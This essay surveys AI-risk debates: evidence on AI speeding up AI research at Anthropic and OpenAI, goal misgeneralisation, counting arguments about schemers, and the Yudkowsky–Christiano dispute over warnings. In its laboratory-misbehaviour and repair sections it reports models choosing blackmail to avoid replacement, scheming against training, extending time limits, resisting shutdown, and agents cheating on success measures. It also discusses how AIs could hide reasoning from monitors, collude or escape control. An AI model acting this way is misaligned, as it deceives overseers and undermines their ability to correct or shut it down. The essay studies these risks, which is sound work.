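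### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's best-known measurement is an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the best models' time horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original chart. By the spring of 2026, the best models had become too capable for the test, and in May METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

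*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update published on 20 November 2026, included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on some kinds of work, according to Newsroom America, but the models were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

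AI's weakness in judgement could slow the loop. Choosing a research direction is hard to practise because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. If AI stays poor at it, human judgement remains a bottleneck however quickly AI writes code.

A sudden jump in the time horizon might reflect an easy stretch of the scale rather than faster AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally hard for an AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady trend, on the other hand, doesn't rule out a later explosion, since the feedback loop might only become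 strong once AI can do most of the research.

### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

Anthropic has published more direct evidence on how much of its research AI does. In its automation index, released in September 2026, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Leading a quarter of the work also does not necessarily make the whole process a quarter faster, because the remaining work can still limit the pace. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

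In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of the same document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

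After an eleven-week investigation, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This includes three unreleased models, which is one reason outsiders could miss the change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about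 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). If it was, ordinary progress since then would look like acceleration.

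Outsiders can't check much of this and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the details could show other companies how to go faster, which is a reasonable excuse for withholding them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

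If the doubling is real, AI must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling or tripling the rate of discovery without extra chips takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary boost keeps growing, and Cotra roughly estimates that it is now tenfold.

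She finds it striking that Anthropic staff report a boost of about twelvefold from their best internal model. This agreement adds little support, though, because METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence. It says people answered them with little thought, and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing.

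If METR's estimate is roughly right, MacAskill's best guess may be too low. He expected three to five years of progress in one year once AI had *fully* automated research, and Anthropic may be making two years of progress per year with human researchers still in charge. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the speed-up may be smaller on the messier work an AI would have to master to threaten humanity.

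### Slower progress at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports less dramatic results for AI agents working alone on real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

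So the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon, when the best models had already reached the 16-hour limit of METR's old test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in practice. He calculates that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

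Naam is right that a test with tidy tasks and automatic scoring will overstate AI's abilities. But OpenAI's figures may understate progress, because staff may give agents harder work as they improve, which would hold down the success rate. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), mentions OpenAI's own warning about this. It also reports that most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models still came from people, though one member of the pre-training team credited an agent with important suggestions. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, progress has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different versions of the index and different, though overlapping, periods, but the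 difference is about a sixth, far less than a doubling.

### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Even a real doubling wouldn't prove that an explosion has begun. Anthropic is still adding chips and staff, and whether growth is self-sustaining depends on what would happen if the company stopped adding them.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this in September, before METR published its findings. They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Based on past data, each doubling of efficiency seems to add about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

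To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, AI was not clearly speeding up engineers. Later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold boost from Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half, as in the example in which the explosion fizzles out.

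Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and changing some of its inputs could easily change the answer. The fourfold boost is self-reported and probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they think the benefit per point has been rising. The paper also lists a more recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. I'd put little weight on either conclusion until companies publish better data on their research spending and on how much each new model contributes.

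 The most useful sign would be a pace that keeps rising while the growth of computing power and staff stays the same.

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence of any that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes passages showing that METR isn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion.

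Several forecasters still moved their dates earlier. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a realistic possibility, and he notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the dates a great deal. Even with no further acceleration, the confidence interval around METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup implies that five years of progress at Anthropic's old pace could take anywhere from 21 to 40 months.

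## Whether training would produce an AI with lethal goals

Fast progress would be much less dangerous if the AI that came out of it shared its makers' goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly wouldn't, and their argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards behaviour. Engineers have no way to reward a goal directly.
2. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training.
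3. Goals that agree in training can call for different actions once conditions change, for example when the AI becomes much more capable.
4. Almost none of the goals that training might produce would leave room for humans if a superintelligence pursued them.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner, and would most likely acquire a mixture of many such preferences, any of which would get the barn painted. The supplement argues that the friendliness of today's chatbots is likewise a balance between many drives, and that nobody knows where that balance would settle in an AI that was smarter or had more control over its surroundings.

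Whether wrong goals would be lethal depends on what a superintelligence would need and what it could do to us. The rest of the argument is about how neural networks learn, and researchers can test some of it now.

### Going right instead of getting the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved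 it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, and the agent learned to go right, apparently because that was easier. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from an ordinary failure of ability, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings stops doing anything sensible. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about something much worse than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause.

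Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through the new levels, which they call τ. One explanation treats the agent as pursuing some reward function. The other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed set of responses and pursues nothing. Averaging over the possible reward functions, and over the possible devices, gives the probability of τ under each explanation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average,

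**p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)**

The agent behaves as if it has a purpose, but one its trainers didn't intend. Researchers can apply this definition without finding a goal written inside the network.

Raw scores can make the problem look smaller than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A player running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

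Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for this kind of failure. Training has to be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy has to correlate with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. They think almost every real-world task meets both. Meeting them doesn't guarantee a wrong goal, though, because the outcome depends mostly on what is easiest for the network to learn.

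In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than as a means to open chests. Harms fears the same thing could happen on a larger scale. An AI that loses computing power or time is less likely to succeed at most training tasks, so he thinks training could instil a lasting desire for power and safety.

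The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent learned to pursue coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those training levels, but the agent learned the intended one. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner during training, the agent still used the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

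The experimenters knew what to vary because they had created the problem themselves, but the developers of a superintelligence would have to work out what to vary before anyone had seen the conditions in which it mattered.

### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that varied training wouldn't be enough, relying heavily on their analogy with human evolution. Junk food and contraception are two of their examples of how our desires diverged from what natural selection favoured. Sperm banks would let a man have hundreds of children, but men aren't eager to donate. In the notes to the supplement's barn-painting page, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an online poll that offered people the chance, for one dollar, to have a million children born around the world, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes. This would be a huge success by the standard of natural selection, but about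 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, since the respondents were not a representative sample and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so humans can't have disappointed it, but also shows how to restate the argument without assuming that it does. In the restated version, reproductive failure corresponds to the "loss function", the measure of error that training reduces. Humans don't want to minimise reproductive failure, so perhaps an AI won't want to minimise its own loss. This argument depends on how similar natural selection is to gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each number in the network would affect the error, then adjusts all of them at once.

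Developers choose what an AI learns from and what they reward, whereas nobody did this for our ancestors. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to dog breeding. Over about ten thousand years, people bred wolves into animals with lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions were mostly bred for aggression. Even so, a superintelligence with the psychology of a dog might replace us with owners who were better at giving it affection.

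Gradient descent also gives much denser feedback than breeding or natural selection, which have to wait for useful mutations. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope adds that during evolution, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human abilities rose sharply once culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI training doesn't discard what a model has learned in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump. Some alignment researchers do expect such a jump, which they call the "sharp left turn", and think alignment will fail to keep up with it.

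Our ancestors also couldn't have wanted to maximise their genetic fitness, since they had no concept of it. A language model can define genetic fitness and describe what people want from an AI. The selective-breeding essay argues that training can connect such a concept to what the model tries to do, but accepts that a model may understand its developers' intentions without adopting them.

Finally, developers can test a model, change the training and test again. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger whose review Harms was answering, adds that developers can read the model's written reasoning and partly inspect the network. Harms agrees that having an intelligent designer who can "check, anticipate, and adapt" is an important difference from evolution. But he thinks Bentham's Bulldog badly underestimates how hard inspection is. He cites a prediction market that gave a 21% chance that anyone would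 fully interpret GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by 2028.

### Why defenders keep the analogy

According to Harms, evolution failed to make us care about descendants because our ancestors had no experience of condoms, and developers face the same difficulty with technologies that don't exist yet. He imagines a person whose mind has been copied into a computer, and who then edits out every desire except an endless enthusiasm for accounting. Almost nothing in a language model's training bears on how an AI should treat such a being, and a superintelligence might have to answer many questions like this. Harms accepts that sufficiently diverse training might prepare an AI for such cases, but he considers relying on this wishful thinking.

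He also thinks present models already have the equivalent of our taste for sugar. Politeness, refusing to reproduce song lyrics, ending answers with a question and telling users what they want to hear all accompany good behaviour in training, but they would make poor ultimate goals. A further weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback is that people's judgements supply the reward, so a model is rewarded for what they approve of even when they are wrong. Harms writes that if slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery.

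Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that the differences between evolution and training make kindness less likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, which is too little for a complete guide to when lying is useful. Making people care about their friends was a simple way to make them seem like good friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it needs such shortcuts less. A model can learn to imitate friendliness without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

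Critics and defenders draw opposite conclusions from the fact that a neural network can absorb far more detail than a genome. The extra capacity could hold a rich understanding of what people value, or a large collection of habits that only resemble it. We can't tell from human evolution which of these would guide an AI's choices, because that depends on how neural networks work. Mechanize complains that the book's central thesis rests on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence. But as Harms points out, the red barn example doesn't involve evolution. Someone who rejects the analogy still has to explain why training would produce the intended goal rather than another that also fits the training data.

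The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry about alien motives seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that small flaws in an AI's motives are dangerous mainly if it has long-term aims and pursues them extremely hard. Developers don't have to build such a system, and AI with intermediate abilities could help with safety research first. Harms also hopes for AI without ambition and researches how to build it, but he doubts that companies will choose it, because they want the most effective agents possible.

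### Do the wrong goals outnumber the right ones?

A counting argument is an argument that training is likely to produce a bad goal because so many bad goals are possible. Carlsmith discussed an influential version in a report on "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. An AI that honestly does what its trainers want needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since good behaviour in training would serve them all. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, so the argument concludes that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

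Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Suppose a network learns addition from 992 problems in which both numbers have at most four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to get the 992 right and answer the others arbitrarily is

**19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)**

Networks trained on some addition problems learn to solve others, even though only a minuscule fraction of the possible ways to fit the training examples would get even half of the remaining problems right. Someone who just counted those possibilities would expect a network almost certainly to memorise its examples and fail at everything else. Networks are capable of learning something worse, since other researchers deliberately produced some that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance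 on new data. Many of these lie close to the networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training ended with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with a nineteenth-century puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside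 the circle. None of these answers is correct until somebody specifies how the chord is chosen. The goals of a future AI raise the same difficulty, because nobody understands the training process that shapes them well enough to assign them probabilities.

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and others reply that the parody should count the programs or networks that could produce each pattern of behaviour, rather than the patterns themselves. A simple rule such as addition takes little space to write down, so more of the network can vary without changing the answers. Counted this way, networks that generalise can outnumber those that memorise, and the parody fails. But the counting argument then depends on which rules are simple for a network, and one critical commenter asks what the counting still adds.

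Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an answer that doesn't depend much on counting. A network that memorises sums gets new sums wrong, so its trainers soon find out. A capable schemer also gets new problems right, as long as it thinks that behaving well will serve its goal. Every goal is then compatible with perfect results in training, and trainers can't use success on held-out tests to work out which one the AI has. Byrnes accepts that this applies only to an AI that understands its situation and can plan a deception. If scheming is ruled out for other reasons, he thinks counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom. He also grants that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this counts at least slightly against scheming.

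Belrose and Pope doubt that future AI will have the kind of inner goal this requires. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a lawsuit. If it searched through vastly more plans, they expect it would find absurd ones whose risk is wrongly estimated as low, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever, rather than schemes to blackmail the management. They think goals are just a convenient way to describe behaviour, and they put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

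They haven't shown nearly enough to justify that figure. Discrediting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is very rare. They do offer some evidence about what training favours. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. But they present this evidence very briefly, and it may not apply to a system that reasons at length about its situation.

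The 2026 post treats counting possible goals as some evidence, but illustrates its limits with a comparison to animals. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that produces legs, because they are useful in so many environments. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AI that won't kill us. The number of bad goals is therefore weak evidence about which one training would find.

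### Misbehaviour in the laboratory

Recent experiments give some direct evidence about what training favours, though in systems well short of superintelligence. In some of them, researchers create a conflict between a model's goal and what its operators want. Todd's *Why AI won't do what we want by default* describes a test in which Anthropic gave its 2025 model Claude Opus 4 emails saying that it would soon be replaced. In tests of this kind, leading models have sometimes chosen blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Todd counts such results among the "controversial" signs that self-preservation and deception are emerging as models become more agentic. Harms cites two further cases. In one, Claude schemed to avoid training that it objected to, and in the other, an automated scientist built by the company Sakana extended the time limit its makers had set.

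Researchers designed the blackmail scenarios to put models under pressure, so the results show what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. The motive is also uncertain, because a model may be confused about which instruction takes priority. Google DeepMind researchers who studied resistance to shutdown found that it went away when they clearly instructed the models to allow shutdown. That is reassuring about present models, but it doesn't address the worry that an AI might stop caring about its instructions.

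Researchers have also tested how far the effects of training spread. In "emergent misalignment", a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* is optimistic overall but treats this as a strange property of AI training, since a person's values don't usually swing so widely after a few recent rewards. Pessimists take it to mean that a small mistake in the training data could affect everything a model does. But good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. Developers have also found ways to limit the damage, such as "inoculation prompting", in which they tell the model during training that they want the bad behaviour. This makes the model less likely to adopt that behaviour elsewhere.

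### Automated repairs

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct alignment failures in small models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It covered ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests.

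For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. It then received a score and tried again. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

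The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method closed:

**(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)**

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score one half. The researchers combined three to five tests of each problem using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only one symptom.

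For each of the ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a further test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger. The retrained models also did better on almost every problem in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Variety in training mattered, as it did with the coin, and optimising for only one test did not produce a lasting improvement.

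For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven problems. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods beat the best human proposals on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

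Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the automated researcher. About 2,400 training examples brought the early version close to the released model's alignment scores, but only on these ten problems. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result, although they have published their code.

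The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they found the agents cheating. The ten failures the agents were supposed to correct included a similar behavior, exploiting a flawed measure of success.

### Why both sides claim the evidence

Optimists can point out that these repairs took little time and few resources, and that they also worked in situations the agents had not trained for. If training could produce only a superficial imitation of good behaviour, we might expect the agents to behave badly in the unfamiliar conversations, but they mostly behaved well. The result also supports the hope that AI will do much of the alignment work itself.

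A pessimist can accept all of this, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that people can already define and measure, in contrast to problems where human judgement is too unreliable to tell whether a fix has worked. The deception they studied was a model saying, under pressure, something it knew to be false. None of the ten problems was a model behaving well because it recognised a test and was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Harms notes that smarter AI is harder to fool, so the tests may become less informative as models improve.

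An aligned AI would behave well in a test, but so would a misaligned AI that was good at hiding its goals. Bad behaviour suggests that training left the wrong drives in place, but it also gives developers a chance to correct them while the AI is weak. This is partly why critics say the doom theory can fit any evidence. But the case for lethal goals would weaken if repairs kept working on larger models, including for failures that nobody had defined in advance. It would become much stronger if repaired models behaved worse whenever a situation did not look like a test.

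Bentham's Bulldog argues that if training led to catastrophic goals by default, today's models should already be considering takeover in their written reasoning, and he sees no sign of it. Harms doesn't expect to see it yet, because such thoughts would have earned no reward in training and he thinks current models have too little strategic awareness to come up with the idea themselves. Once models do think of takeover, he expects their first thoughts about it to sound benevolent, for example that the AI needs to reach more people to help everyone, not just one user. Someone reading this in a model's reasoning might not recognise it as a warning.

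## Whether humanity would get warnings and second chances

Developers could survive a mistake about an AI's goals if they discovered it while the AI was still weak enough to stop. Yudkowsky accepts that they will discover some mistakes this way. He worries that the methods they develop on weak systems will have to work the first time they are used on a system that could kill everyone.

### The first critical try

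The first critical try may begin without anyone noticing. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists several kinds of AI that would be capable enough to start it. One could build nanotechnology and has its makers' permission to do so. Others could get onto the internet without permission and hire a person to help them, build a smarter successor on computers they had broken into, or manipulate anyone they could exchange messages with. In most of these cases nobody has asked the AI to do anything dangerous, so a company could start the critical try during what it considers a routine test.

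Humanity would also face a deadline, because less careful developers would soon build the same kind of AI. Yudkowsky thinks this deadline would be a terrible threat by historical standards even if researchers had unlimited safe attempts before it. He thinks the same of having only one attempt, even with unlimited time to prepare.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why tests on weaker systems might miss the deadliest problems. The main one is that an AI can't seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it has a realistic chance of succeeding. Similarly, an employer who has never left a cashier alone with the safe knows little about what the cashier would do there. Researchers can simulate a chance to take over in a laboratory and train the AI not to take it. But Yudkowsky expects this training to produce a collection of narrow habits that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence,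 because it would be thinking very different thoughts.

An AI that understands its situation could also mislead its testers, even about how clever it is. If developers train an AI until a tool that detects bad thoughts stops finding any, they reward it partly for having fewer bad thoughts and partly for hiding them better. If abilities improve quickly, many problems could appear at about the same time. In Yudkowsky's version of the evolution analogy, human desires served reproduction fairly well for tens of thousands of years, until a burst of new technology, including contraception, broke the connection in several ways at once.

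### What Christiano grants

In the most thorough early reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, mostly without arguing for them.

He concedes that there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman without meeting any strong obstacle near the human level. He thinks that once AI has a large effect on the world, it will probably transform it beyond recognition within years, perhaps months. He also agrees that a very wide range of motives could produce good behaviour in training, and he doubts there is any reward signal that he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise.

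He is almost as gloomy as Yudkowsky about warnings. He thinks there may be no "fire alarm", meaning that experts may not agree about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. Even if they did agree, the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. A decision not to build powerful AI would require a kind of cooperation that countries have often failed to achieve even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

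Christiano also shares part of the worry about the first critical try. People usually solve technical problems by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks no existing plan is likely to work without a lot of revision, and that many alignment projects don't address the key difficulties, partly because researchers prefer problems they can make progress on. One commenter under the post is more hopeful than either man about commercial pressure. The commenter argues that a company can't sell a system for running a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things, so some products may not be profitable until developers have solved at least part of the problem.

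### What Christiano disputes

Christiano's first objection is that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks researchers can learn a lot by studying small models of alignment failures, trying to meet standards for understanding neural networks that are still out of reach, and working on unanswered theoretical questions. In his view, having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, because they can carry on without solving it, but has a smaller effect on the science.

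*AGI Ruin* says that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, so Yudkowsky presumably thinks they can't learn *enough*. This is harder to refute or establish than the claim that they can't learn anything.

Christiano then responds to the estimate that about half of all alignment problems will first appear after AI has started to feign good behaviour. He thinks this hardly affects the overall chance of success, because researchers can study feigned good behaviour in advance. If they don't solve it, they die whatever the other problems are, and if they do, they can then see the other problems and study those too. This is a good reply as long as researchers can tell whether they have solved it. Good test results wouldn't be enough, so they would probably need to look inside the network. Christiano considers Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about this kind of research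 and mostly ignorant of its current state, though he agrees that it is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it.

He also doubts that AI will go suddenly from safe to deadly. Developers keep training their systems as the systems improve, so nothing they are likely to do requires one huge transfer from low intelligence to high. An AI would find it difficult to hide its abilities while waiting for an opportunity, because training rewards impressive results and selects against systems that hold back. People will therefore have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design advanced nanotechnology. This is a strong reason to expect warnings about AI's abilities, but a weaker reason to expect warnings about its goals, which a capable AI could hide while still impressing its makers.

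A central part of Christiano's disagreement is that he expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks AI that can double the pace of AI research should also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. He argues that people could use work from an AI they didn't fully trust, because in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. He grants that this doesn't make the problem go away, since if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI would. After a commenter questioned it, he also retracted a stronger claim, that AI would make human alignment researchers obsolete while it was still worse than people in many ways.

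If AI can contribute in this way, humanity may not need the drastic "pivotal act" that Yudkowsky thinks a safe AI would have to perform. Christiano suggests that aligned systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using resources that a hostile AI might otherwise have used to grow. Weaker and safer systems could do much of this. By contrast, an AI company powerful enough to dictate policy to the world would look like a mortal threat to existing states, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond.

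If people set AI systems to watch each other, Yudkowsky expects the systems to end up cooperating against their makers, perhaps by reasoning about each other's code. Christiano thinks early systems will be too messy for that and will have to judge one another by their behaviour, as people do. He adds that developers needn't rely on the systems' goals, because they can train one AI to find compelling objections to another's proposals.

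Many of Christiano's remaining objections are about Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky infers that alignment is extremely hard largely from his own experience of working on it. But very few people had worked on it by 2022, and Christiano thinks MIRI would probably be unable to solve most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that would let people switch it off is therefore weak evidence that no such AI is possible. An objection to one version of a safety method doesn't rule out a better version, because future researchers can choose the details. Christiano offers to test both men's judgement with predictions, and notes that Yudkowsky was wrong to doubt that the Higgs boson existed and to expect AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

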